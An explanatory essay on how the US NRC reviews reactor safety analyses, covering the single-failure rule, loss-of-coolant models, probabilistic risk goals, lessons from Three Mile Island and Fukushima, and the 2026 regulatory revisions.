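The best known of these is the single-failure rule, which requires the analysis to assume the worst single failure in the safety equipment in addition to the fault that starts the accident. A plant might have three emergency pumps, any two of which can cool the core. If the accident starts with a break in the pipe that carries water from one pump, that water spills onto the floor. The analysis must then assume that a second pump fails, and the third can't cool the core alone. The plant would need another pump or larger ones.

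It isn't always obvious which failure is worst. The fuel may get hotter if only a cooling pump fails than if the loss of an emergency generator stops both the pump and the containment sprays. The sprays lower the pressure in the containment, and at lower pressure it is harder for water to refill the core.

The rule is stricter about some kinds of failure than others. The 2023 draft of Section 15.0 covers every kind of single failure in electrical and control equipment, at any time during the event. For pumps and valves, it covers parts that don't move when they should or move when they shouldn't. It covers leaks and blockages only when they cause an accident or happen during long-term cooling.

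The analyst may rely only on safety-related equipment as the main defence. The staff sometimes allow ordinary equipment as a backup. After a steam pipe breaks, for example, some ordinary valves in the steam and feedwater systems can count if the single failure has disabled the safety-related valve. Ordinary equipment on standby can't count as the main defence. If ordinary equipment is already running, the analyst assumes it behaves in whichever permitted way gives the worst result, as with the runaway control rod.

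The analysis also assumes that the accident starts from unfavourable conditions within the plant's permitted operating range. If the reactor is set to shut down automatically at 2,400 psi and the instruments could be wrong by 30 psi, the analyst should assume that it shuts down at 2,430 psi, after the longest expected delay. Some of these assumptions then become operating rules. If the analysis relies on a pump, the plant's technical specifications must limit how the plant may operate without it.

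Pessimistic assumptions are easier to review than a statistical analysis, but with enough of them, nobody knows how far the result is from what would happen. An applicant can't use pessimism in one part of a model to excuse a weakness in another. If it wants to do less testing because its model is conservative, it has to show how far the whole model errs on the safe side.

### Two routes for a loss of coolant

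The regulation on emergency cooling, 10 CFR 50.46, allows two kinds of model for loss-of-coolant accidents. One is a conservative model with the features listed in Appendix K to Part 50. The analyst normally has to assume, for example, that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than a 1971 standard predicts. The analyst must also calculate the reaction between hot cladding and steam with the Baker-Just equation, which tends to overestimate it at high temperatures. The company doesn't have to calculate the model's uncertainty, because the prescribed assumptions are supposed to cover it.

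Since the NRC changed the rule in 1988, companies have also been able to use a realistic model, often called a best-estimate model. If they do, they must account for the uncertainty and show a high probability, in practice usually 95%, that the results stay within the limits.

Here is an invented example. A company's best estimate of the peak cladding temperature is 1,900°F, which is 300°F below the limit. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200°F, and 95% of such a distribution lies below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the average:

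**Upper bound = 1,900 + 1.645 × 200 = 2,229°F**

The best estimate is well below the 2,200°F limit, but the upper bound is 29°F above it, so the analysis fails. The cladding has about a 7% chance of exceeding the limit. The company could lower the reactor's power or run more experiments to reduce the uncertainty. If the standard deviation fell to 180°F, the upper bound would be 2,196°F and the analysis would pass without any change to the plant.

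Real uncertainties rarely fit such a simple curve, so analysts often run the program many times with randomly chosen inputs. The probability that 59 runs all fall in the lowest 95% of possible results is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the highest of the 59 results is at or above the 95% bound. A company could get a misleadingly low maximum by repeating the whole set until one came out low, so a reviewer needs to know how many sets it ran.

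An Appendix K model is easier to check, because the reviewer can go through the list of required features. But it might calculate 2,300°F for the plant in the example and force the company to run it at lower power for no good reason. A realistic model estimates the actual margin better, and companies have used such models to justify running plants at higher power. Its weakness is that the upper bound includes only the uncertainties somebody thought of.

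Appendix K also fits some new reactors poorly. NuScale followed it in building its model, but left out cladding swelling and the reaction between cladding and steam. Its reactor is designed to keep the fuel under water throughout a loss of coolant, so the cladding never gets hot enough for either to happen. Anyone using the model has to explain how the plant still complies with Appendix K, or ask for an exemption.

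NuScale also made its method less pessimistic when it raised the power of each module from 160 to 250 megawatts of heat. It used the new heat-flow equation and began to count the mixing of water between the hottest fuel assembly and its neighbours. Both changes made the model more realistic, but reviewers should still look closely at the combination of higher power and a less pessimistic method, because the plant needs more cooling while the method allows for less error.

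### Approving a method once

To avoid a new review of the same method for every plant that uses it, a company can submit the method in a topical report. If the staff approve it, later applicants can refer to the report instead of defending the method from the beginning. The NRC approved another TerraPower method in 2025 with the usual wording, that the report is acceptable "to the extent specified and under the limitations and conditions" that come with it.

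In the draft evaluation of NuScale's loss-of-coolant model, the NRC staff set 13 conditions, including these:

- The water must stay above the top of the fuel in every pipe break that the applicant analyses.
- The applicant must use version 1.7 of NuScale's program, unless it changes the program through a process that the NRC has approved.
- The approval covers only the 250-megawatt module. An applicant with a different design has to show that the model also works for it.
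- The applicant needs separate approval for its assumptions about single failures, electrical power and any operator actions that it relies on.

The reviewer of a later application checks that the applicant has met each condition. If the applicant's calculation showed the water falling slightly below the top of the fuel, the reviewer couldn't accept the result, because NuScale's model has no valid way to calculate the temperature of exposed fuel. This is true even though the real cladding temperature might still be far below 2,200°F.

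The NRC can also approve a method that is far from finished. TerraPower's 2025 report uses five models to analyse accidents that could release radioactive material from its sodium-cooled Natrium reactor. Parts of every model were incomplete, and the models left out three of the ten accidents TerraPower had identified. The NRC staff approved the report on the condition that anyone who uses it completes the missing work. This gives the company early feedback, but an outsider who heard only that the NRC had approved the method would think it was more complete than it is.

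According to Section 15.0.2, the NRC can't legally enforce a restriction that appears only in its own safety evaluation, so the company has to add the restriction to the approved description of the model.

### How much to review after a small change

The staff wrote Section 15.0.2 partly because of problems the NRC had identified at the Maine Yankee plant and the ACRS had raised in its review of the AP600, a reactor with passive safety systems. By April 2000, an ACRS subcommittee thought the SRP section was ready for public comment but the guide needed substantial improvement. After the staff published both drafts, the industry complained that it would be a burden to go through the whole process for each small change to an approved method.

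The staff responded with a graded approach, in which the depth of review depends on how new and how conservative the model is, how complicated the event is, and how much the plant has changed. A pump trip in a pressurized-water reactor involves only a few physical processes, and there may be enough data from real plants to skip the scaling analysis. A large pipe break needs the full process.

In its 2002 letter, *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120 and Standard Review Plan Section 15.0.2*, the ACRS supported the graded approach and said the guide would be useful to applicants, the staff and the committee itself. Its only reservation was that the guide and the plan section described the approach somewhat differently, and it recommended publishing both for comment once the staff had fixed this.

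The NRC (2003) reissued the drafts in January, and companies again asked how the process would apply to small changes. In *Publication of Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120*, Eltawila (2005) told the committee that the staff had reconciled the documents and added a worked example of a small change to an existing model. The final versions came out that December, seven years after the subcommittee's first meeting on them. The argument about small changes continues, and the NRC has since proposed approving a company's validation programme instead of each individual change.

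### When the staff do their own calculation

Under Section 15.0.2, reviewers can also choose to run an independent calculation. They might do it to check whether the company ranked a process too low, or to check its uncertainty estimate. If most of the uncertainty comes from one or two parts of the model, a simple hand calculation may be enough. Otherwise, the staff may need a detailed computer analysis, with help from the NRC's research office.

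The NRC needs its own computer programs and experts for this work. In a research plan that followed a 1994 commitment to the Commissioners, the agency pledged to maintain several programs, including RELAP5 and TRAC, and to keep enough in-house expertise to use them.

A check calculation by the NRC staff can reveal more if it differs more from the company's own calculation. If the staff put the company's input data into another program, as the 1975 review plan allowed, they might find an error in the company's program but would probably miss a wrong pipe diameter in the data. Related programs may also share errors. NuScale developed its program from RELAP5-3D, the Idaho National Laboratory's version of RELAP5, so if the staff checked it with RELAP5, the two programs could agree because both contained the same mistake. Comparing both programs' results with experimental data would be a better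 test.

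## Numerical risk goals for severe accidents

A plant can pass every calculation in its safety analysis and still have a core melt, because more can go wrong in a real accident than the analyst has to assume. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling even though the pumps were working. About half the core melted. An analysis that assumed one initiating fault and one equipment failure wouldn't have included the operators' mistake.

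Regulators had long found reasonable assurance of safety without estimating the remaining risk. They had no method for estimating it until the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 NRC history by Hossein Nourbakhsh. Within two months of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) recommended that the NRC consider numerical safety goals. The Commission issued its final policy on them in 1986.

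### Adding up the ways to damage a core

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that estimates how often accident sequences occur and what harm they do. Analysts start with an event such as losing power from the grid, estimate its frequency, and trace what happens if each safety system works or fails.

Suppose, for example, that a plant loses the grid once in 20 years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in 0.04% of cases. Suppose also that in one case out of ten, workers don't restore power before the core overheats. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is:

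**0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or once in 500,000 years**

But both generators might fail for the same reason, such as contaminated fuel, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 5% of each generator's failures are of this kind, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.14%, and the frequency of core damage more than triples.

Analysts add up the frequencies of all the accident sequences to get the plant's core damage frequency, whereas the screening test for aircraft and explosions applies to one external hazard at a time. A more extensive PRA also estimates how often radioactive material escapes and how many people it harms.

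### From the risk of dying to the frequency of core damage

The Commission's 1986 policy has two goals. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be no greater than the risk from competing ways to generate electricity. The Commission set two numerical objectives for judging whether plants meet these goals. For an average person within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

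Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, give the usual numerical values. They imply that about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year and 2 in 1,000 die of cancer:

**Prompt death: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year**

**Cancer death: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year**

As in the accident analysis, NRC reviewers mostly use stand-ins that concern only the plant. For new designs, SRP Section 19.0, the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation for New Reactors* (2015), has these goals:

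- Core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴ per reactor-year).
- A large release of radioactive material happens less than once in 1,000,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁶).
- The containment fails in less than a tenth of core damage accidents.
- In the more likely severe accidents, the containment stays intact for about 24 hours after core damage begins.

The ACRS recommended the three frequencies and probabilities between 1980 and 1987. They can't be calculated from the health goals, and they aren't fully consistent with each other. If a plant had core damage once in 10,000 years and its containment failed in a tenth of those accidents, the containment would fail once in 100,000 years, which could be ten times as often as the goal for large releases allows.

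The NRC also never defined a large release. Its staff concluded in 1993 that under any definition, a frequency of 10⁻⁶ would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the Commission agreed to end work on a definition. Canada, Finland, Japan and South Korea use a fixed quantity, 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, which at least makes designs easier to compare.

Making a plant safer can cause it to miss the containment goal. A design might average 10 core damage accidents in a million years, with the containment failing in 0.8 of them, or 8%. Suppose the designer then eliminates eight accidents that the containment would have survived. The containment still fails 0.8 times in a million years, but this is now 40% of the remaining accidents, so the design misses the goal. In 1990, the Commission told the staff to avoid discouraging accident prevention in this way.

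These figures are goals rather than legal limits. The Commission decided in 1990 that PRA results were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. Part 52 does require applicants to describe their PRA, its results, and the features that prevent or limit severe accidents. A design with an estimated core damage frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ would miss the 10⁻⁴ goal without breaking a rule, but the reviewer would have trouble finding that it "compares favorably" with the goal.

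### What reviewers do with the estimate

Reviewers spend much of their effort on what the applicant learned from the PRA. Under Section 19.0, they check whether the applicant looked for places where a few failures could lead to core damage, and whether it used the results to choose between designs. They also compare the design with plants from the mid-1980s to see which features reduce risk.

The applicant has to rank the importance of equipment and operator actions in two ways, by how much the risk would rise if the item always failed and by how much the risk would fall if it never failed. A very reliable valve may score high on the first measure and low on the second, because the plant depends on it but improving it wouldn't reduce the risk much. Reviewers in other branches use the rankings to decide what to examine most closely.

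Some results need closer scrutiny. The forces that drive passive cooling systems are small, and the uncertainty in them can be as large as the forces themselves, so applicants may need to repeat the analysis with pessimistic values. For digital controls, the staff suggest an audit if an applicant claims that common-cause failures are more than ten times rarer than in other equipment.

A standard design has no site and therefore no earthquake frequency, so reviewers accept a margin instead. The applicant must show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure is at most 5% in an earthquake 1.67 times as strong as the one in the design. For a plant designed for a ground acceleration of 0.3 g, that means about 0.5 g. This test is sensible, but it doesn't produce a frequency to add to the core damage total.

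The PRA also gets less formal scrutiny than the accident calculations. Since 2007, applicants have submitted a description and results but kept the full model at their offices, where the staff can inspect it. The quality assurance rules for design-basis work don't apply to the PRA, and an applicant for a design certification doesn't need an outside peer review before applying. If the applicant can't justify the model's quality, the staff should audit it. These arrangements are reasonable for results that serve only as goals, but they would be harder to defend if more depended on the results, as under the NRC's 2026 proposals.

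### Changing a plant that already runs

When an owner wants to change an operating plant, the NRC can consider how much the change would add to the risk. The method is in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), which sorts changes into three regions:

| Region | Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | How the staff treat the request |
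|---|---|---|
| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | They would not normally consider it |
| II | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | They consider it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ |
| III | Below 10⁻⁶ | They consider it without a calculated total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 10⁻⁴ |

Suppose an owner wants to take an emergency generator out of service for two weeks at a time instead of three days. The change would add 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the plant's core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which puts it in Region II. The new total would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of 10⁻⁴, so the request passes this test even though the risk of core damage rises by 25%.

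The owner must also check the frequency of large early releases, which escape before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The boundaries for this frequency are ten times lower. If a tenth of the added accidents caused such a release, the increase would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is again in Region II, so the total would have to be below 10⁻⁵.

The change must satisfy five principles, and keeping any increase in risk small is only one of them. The change must also comply with the regulations, unless the owner requests an exemption. It must preserve defence in depth, meaning that the plant still has several layers of protection in case one fails. For the generator, the reviewer might ask whether one cause could disable the remaining power supplies, or whether the plant would rely too heavily on workers connecting a portable generator. The plant must also keep sufficient safety margins, so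 it still has to satisfy the engineering codes and the accident criteria. Finally, the owner must monitor the effects, for instance by tracking how often the remaining generators fail to start.

The staff describe the lines between regions as "intentionally blurry" and review a request more closely when the result is near a line. They also consider the cumulative effect of changes, since an owner could otherwise add a lot of risk in small steps. An owner that combines several changes can't offset more risk from likely events with less risk from unlikely ones such as earthquakes. In SRP Chapter 19, the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2002), the staff wrote that risk analysis "will inform, but it will not determine regulatory decisions".

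### A target curve for advanced reactors

Core damage is hard to define for some advanced reactors, such as those whose fuel is already a liquid. Regulators can instead compare how often each accident happens with the dose it would cause. F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested a similar criterion in 1967, using the amount of iodine released instead of dose. In a 2007 feasibility study, which was not agency policy, NRC researchers proposed a frequency-consequence curve for future American plants.

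The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, later included a target curve in its guidance NEI 18-04, which the NRC endorsed in 2020:

| Type of event | Frequency per plant-year | Target dose at the site boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | Above 1 in 100 | 0.1 rem for a yearly event, rising to 1 rem for rarer ones |
| Design basis event | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 rem, rising to 25 rem |
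| Beyond-design-basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10 million | 25 rem, rising to 750 rem |

A dose of 750 rem would probably be fatal, and the target for it is very strict. Multiplying frequency by dose gives 0.01 rem a year at the top of the design basis range, 0.0025 at the bottom, and less than 0.0004 for the rarest events. The curve therefore allows a lower average risk from rare, severe accidents than from milder ones, as the older dose limits do.

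The applicant plots each event against the curve. Events near or above the curve need more attention, but it isn't a strict boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. The applicant also compares the total risk from all events with the 1986 health goals. The ordinary 25 rem limit still applies to a separate set of conservative accident calculations.

The NRC's new licensing framework, 10 CFR Part 53, also gives risk estimates a larger role. The agency published the rule on 30 March 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Applicants can still use Parts 50 and 52, but those who choose Part 53 use a PRA to classify equipment and to plan for emergencies and security. They also propose their own overall risk measures and objectives, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*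 (2026). An applicant could therefore propose a method that uses the NEI curve, but would have to justify it as part of its overall case.

### The same change in other countries

Gordon and colleagues summarised a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations. The regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria for a plant's overall risk, although Swedish plant owners have to define their own. For core damage at existing plants, Switzerland has a legal limit of 10⁻⁴ and an objective of 10⁻⁵. The usual figure for new plants is 10⁻⁵, ten times stricter than the American goal.

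The British regulator uses two levels for the yearly risk of death to a person outside the site. A new facility should keep this risk below 1 in 10,000. Once the risk is below 1 in 1,000,000, the regulator generally stops seeking further improvements. Between the two levels, the owner has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Countries differ even more over changes to existing plants. The generator request, which would add 5 × 10⁻⁶ to a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵, would fare like this:

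| Country | Treatment of the increase |
|---|---|
| United States, Mexico | Possible, because the total stays below 10⁻⁴ |
| South Korea | Needs a detailed assessment |
| Czech Republic | Just too large, because the increase must be less than 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Switzerland | Too large, because the increase must be less than 10⁻⁷ |
| Hungary | Too large, because plant changes may not increase risk at all |

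The physics of the generator is the same everywhere, so these differences come from policy. A PRA can't determine how much added risk is worth accepting for cheaper or more flexible operation, so the regulator has to decide.

### How far to trust the numbers

An older critique by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which had the same Westinghouse design and the same owner. Watts Bar's estimated accident risk was originally about 13 times as high as Sequoyah's, but only twice as high after some recalculation. If the estimated increase in the generator example were too low by a similar factor of six, the true increase would be 3 × 10⁻⁵, well into Region I.

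The group also argued that a backup shutdown system in General Electric plants had been much less reliable in practice than the risk studies claimed. Both examples are reasons to distrust a precise-looking total, although they don't show that every estimate is too low.

NRC staff acknowledge many of the limitations. Analysts can represent uncertainty about a pump's failure rate with a range of values. They can test a doubtful assumption, such as how operators behave under stress, by changing it and rerunning the model. Allowing for something the model leaves out is much harder. The staff write in Regulatory Guide 1.174 that nobody can yet explicitly calculate how an organisation's performance affects a plant's risk, and a badly run plant might have more human errors and more common-cause failures at once.

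Analysts have also traditionally modelled one reactor at a time. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami led to three core melts. Gordon and colleagues describe how the accident raised the question of setting goals for a whole site. Four reactors could each meet the goals while their combined risk was much higher than the estimate for any one of them.

Operating experience can't do much to check the estimates, because the accidents are rare. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, they would have about one such accident a century. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That rate, about one in 4,000 reactor-years, is worse than the American goal. It combines very different designs, so it is weak evidence about any particular new plant. But it is a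 good reason to be wary of estimates hundreds of times below the goal, because a single overlooked cause could account for most of the real risk.

The best argument for PRA is that it directs attention to the right problems. In 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, the study found that small leaks and operator errors mattered more than the large pipe breaks that the rules focused on. The ACRS acknowledged in 1987 that analysts couldn't calculate risk precisely, but argued that the staff and industry would make more balanced decisions with PRA and safety goals than without them. This seems right, because engineers have to decide which accidents deserve the most effort even if they don't estimate frequencies.

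PRA is more reliable for comparing two versions of the same plant than for showing that a plant is safe enough. If the model overstates the risk of fires, for example, the error largely cancels out when the owner compares two generator schedules that don't affect fires. An error in the common-cause estimate for the generators wouldn't cancel out, because the comparison depends on that estimate. The owner's best protection against such an error is another source of power that doesn't share the generators' weaknesses.

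## Where fixed criteria fell short and what would replace them

A safety review can fail in several ways. The applicant may not have been required to analyse the event that happened, the limit may have been set wrongly, or the method may have given the wrong answer. People may also have applied sound requirements, limits and methods badly. Regulators need to know which failure occurred, because a stricter temperature limit does not address an accident that nobody analysed.

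### A small leak at Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident began with an ordinary fault, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but the valve stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the electrical signal to open the valve stopped, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. Water escaped for more than two hours.

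Meanwhile, steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the tank that controls the pressure, and the water level there rose. The operators had learned never to let that tank fill, so they cut back the emergency cooling. They had no instrument that showed the water level in the reactor itself.

The NRC's 1975 review plan already had a section on a relief valve that opens by mistake. Applicants analysed this event assuming that the emergency pumps would start and keep running. At Three Mile Island the pumps did start, but the operators then turned them down, which applicants had not been required to analyse. The main fault was therefore that the required analyses left this case out. The 2,200°F limit on cladding temperature was reasonable, since the worst damage came after the cladding had gone far beyond it.

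The attention to large pipe breaks made this gap harder to see. Treating the large break as the bounding case accounted for the demands on the equipment but not for what the operators might do. It was roughly true that pumps able to handle the largest break could also handle a small one. But a small leak goes on for hours, which gives the operators time to make it worse, while the worst of a large break is over in minutes, before anyone can do much.

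There had also been a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there cut back the emergency cooling too. Little harm came of it because the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A better acceptance criterion wouldn't have fixed that, because somebody had to read about the event and tell the operators who might face another.

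The dose calculation was one of the least realistic in the safety analysis, but applicants' assumption of a melted core inside an intact containment was close to what happened at Three Mile Island. Almost half the cladding reacted with steam, against a limit of 1%, and some of the hydrogen burned, but the containment held. The NRC puts the highest dose to any member of the public at about 0.1 rem, compared with the 25 rem it allows in the calculation, and treats the difference as a sign of how cautious the calculation is. That inference is fair for accidents in which the containment stays intact, but it doesn't apply to those in which the containment fails.

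### Failures that came together

The NRC has twice required plants to prepare for combinations of failures that the ordinary accident analysis left out, both times after years of argument and some unpleasant experience.

An adviser to the ACRS warned in 1969 that a reactor's automatic shutdown system might fail when the plant needed it. This happened in February 1983 at the Salem plant in New Jersey. The system sent the shutdown signal, but the two circuit breakers didn't open to drop the control rods, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual shutdown button at almost the same moment. The NRC issued its rule on failure of automatic shutdown, or "failure to scram", in 1984.

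Coverage was again the main problem, because analysts normally stopped at a single failure. But how they applied the single-failure rule also contributed. Both breakers at Salem contained the same badly maintained component, so their failure should have counted as a single one. The breakers looked independent on a drawing, and an analyst would have had to consider how workers maintained them to see that they weren't.

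The station blackout rule followed in 1988. It requires a plant to cope with a blackout for a set time, and most owners showed their plants could do so for four or eight hours. For both events, the NRC accepted more realistic calculations and some equipment that isn't safety-related. In the July 2026 proposal, the NRC explains that it first considered putting such events in the design basis but decided that experience showed they "can be adequately addressed" with lighter treatment.

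### The flood at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant lost outside power for more than a week in March 2011, so a plan for eight hours wouldn't have been enough. An earthquake cut off the grid, and the emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the generators, the electrical switchgear and many of the batteries, all on low floors, and three reactor cores melted.

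Japanese regulators had reviewed Fukushima Daiichi, so the accident there doesn't test the SRP directly, but it does test the kind of criterion the SRP relies on. The list of hazards included tsunamis, and the requirement that safety equipment keep working in the worst expected flood was sensible, but the estimate of that flood was too low. The owner, Tepco, had designed for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, and the main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

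The method was partly at fault because it relied heavily on historical earthquakes, and the record was short compared with the time between the largest ones. How the method was applied mattered at least as much. In 2008 Tepco's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, and the company asked for more study instead of building defences. A criterion is of little use when an owner has a better estimate and doesn't act on it, unless the regulator requires the owner to report the estimate and respond to it.

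In March 2012 the NRC told every American plant to re-estimate its flood and earthquake hazards using the data and methods it would expect for a new reactor. At most sites, the new flood estimate exceeded the original design for at least one cause of flooding, often heavy rain on the site itself. Where the earthquake estimate had risen a lot, the NRC asked for a new risk assessment. These plants had met the criteria when the NRC licensed them. The criteria had stayed much the same while the evidence about rain, rivers and faults had changed, and the NRC had no routine for rechecking the hazards at plants it had already licensed.

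The agency also ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power. The staff wanted the permanent rule to require owners to protect this equipment against the newly estimated hazards. In January 2019 the Commission voted 3–2 to remove that requirement and deal with the matter plant by plant. Commissioner Jeff Baran, who voted against, objected that owners could then prepare for outdated hazards. His objection seems strong, because the equipment is there in case the original estimates turn out to be too low.

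### Cladding that turns brittle sooner

For the cladding, the number itself was wrong. The 17% oxidation limit, which is meant to keep cladding from becoming too brittle, came from tests on fresh metal. In a working reactor, the cladding slowly corrodes and absorbs some of the hydrogen that corrosion releases, so after several years its properties differ from those of the metal tested.

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory tested this for the NRC. They heated pieces of cladding in steam to up to about 1,200°C, cooled them with water, cut them into rings and squeezed the rings to see whether they bent or cracked. Cladding with little hydrogen stayed flexible up to roughly the permitted level of oxidation. Cladding from fuel that had spent a long time in a reactor turned brittle at less than half that level, because hydrogen helps oxygen spread into the metal. An applicant could calculate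 12% oxidation for an old fuel rod and meet the limit, even though the rod might shatter.

The NRC had the main results in 2008. It proposed new cladding criteria in 2014, and the staff sent the Commission a draft final rule in 2016, but the Commission never issued it. The old limit is still binding, 18 years after the agency learned that it is too loose for some fuel. The staff had checked in 2011 that the operating plants had enough margin to be safe in the meantime, which was a sensible precaution but may also have removed the urgency.

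The July 2026 package addresses the problem again with a new section, 50.46a. Three accompanying draft guides explain how to test a zirconium alloy, including how long it can stay hot before its oxide layer stops protecting it, and how to set limits from the results. Companies using the new section would also have to report errors differently. At present, an error in a loss-of-coolant calculation counts as significant if it changes the peak cladding temperature by more than 50°F. Suppose a corrected program shows the cladding staying near its peak temperature for five minutes instead of two. The peak is the same, so the error isn't significant, although the cladding would be much more brittle. Under the proposal, a change of more than one percentage point in the calculated oxidation would also count as significant.

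The new criteria would be voluntary. The same section would treat the largest pipe breaks more leniently because they are so rare, but only for companies that accept the better cladding limits. For example, these companies could ask to count some equipment that isn't safety-related. It is a clever bargain, and after Three Mile Island it is hard to object to spending less effort on the very largest breaks. But a company that doesn't want the relief could keep using the 17% limit, even though its old fuel rods would be just as brittle.

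### When criteria control too much

Nobody investigates a limit that is too strict, because no accident follows. The cost turns up as delay and paperwork instead.

Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first American reactors to go through the newer licensing route from approval to operation. Their certified design included much information that the owner couldn't change without the NRC's agreement. During construction, the plant needed nearly 200 licence amendments. In some cases the owner had to request one to edit a bibliography, because the whole document containing it was protected. For some changes, the owner also had to show why the benefit outweighed the loss of standardisation. The NRC never turned down a request from Vogtle on that ground alone, so the requirement added a lot of paperwork, apparently without changing any decisions.

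The same system also controlled too little. In 2012 the NRC staff noticed that the owner of a certified design might be able to take some severe-accident equipment permanently out of service without asking the NRC. The Commission approved a plan that year to fix this, but no certified design includes the fix yet. The July package would add it. The designers of the change process had defined its scope by certain documents, which turned out to be a poor guide to what mattered for safety.

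The control room dose limit of 5 rem has a similar history. It came from the annual limit for radiation workers, although its purpose is to test whether the ventilation and shielding are good enough for a very rare accident. The NRC argues that meeting the low limit can require more maintenance, which exposes workers to more real radiation in order to reduce a calculated dose that nobody is likely to receive. Some commenters on an earlier version of the plan worried about raising the limit to 10 rem, and the agency replied that the everyday limits for workers would stay the same. That reply is reasonable, but a designer who can use 10 rem may well build a less protective control room than one who has to meet 5.

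### The executive order and the July package

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It sets a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and directs the NRC to completely revise its regulations and guidance. The NRC's tracking page, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, gives deadlines of nine months for proposals and 18 months for final rules. In March 2026 the page listed more than two dozen rules.

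The most important one for reactor reviews is the licensing package of 1 July 2026. It has 17 measures, on subjects ranging from emergency planning to the definition of "construction", and comes with 24 draft guidance documents. The NRC estimates that the package would save the agency and the industry a combined $1.86 billion.

Many of the measures would move reviewers away from prescriptive and deterministic rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains the terms. A prescriptive rule fixes the method an applicant must use, while a performance-based rule fixes a measurable outcome and leaves the method open. A risk-informed rule takes into account how likely an event is, and a deterministic rule does not. The 17% limit is a fairly good example of why these labels can be hard to apply. It is a stand-in for cladding that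 doesn't shatter, though it looks like a measurable outcome itself, and the new guides would let companies test for shattering more directly.

The NRC also acknowledges that the events in Chapter 15 of the SRP "can have limited applicability" to newer light-water designs and to reactors without water. A sodium-cooled reactor, for example, runs at close to atmospheric pressure, so a broken pipe doesn't empty it in a burst of steam, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. The chapter's examples cover pipe breaks at length but don't mention sodium fires. This mismatch affects the rest of the review, because applicants use the list of events to decide which equipment is safety-related and needs the strictest quality controls.

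One alternative to giving applicants a list of events is to teach them how to search for them. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* is a guide to finding a design's initiating events and tracing the sequences that follow, whatever the technology. The July package does not revise the SRP's accident chapter. Only one of its 24 drafts is an SRP section, 14.3, which covers the inspections and tests of a finished plant. If the package became final as proposed, reviewers could be working with new definitions in the regulations and an accident chapter from 2007.

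### Numbers for sorting events

The executive order calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments deal with credible, realistic risks. In response, the NRC would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in its general regulations for the first time. The definitions would be mandatory for anyone who applied 180 days or more after the rule took effect, and optional for everyone else.

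The thresholds are in a draft guide, DG-1454, not in the regulation, so the staff can change them without another rulemaking, and an applicant could justify different ones without an exemption. The guide would sort events mainly by how often the initiating event happens, along with some qualitative criteria. The industry's NEI 18-04 guidance instead uses the frequency of the whole accident sequence.

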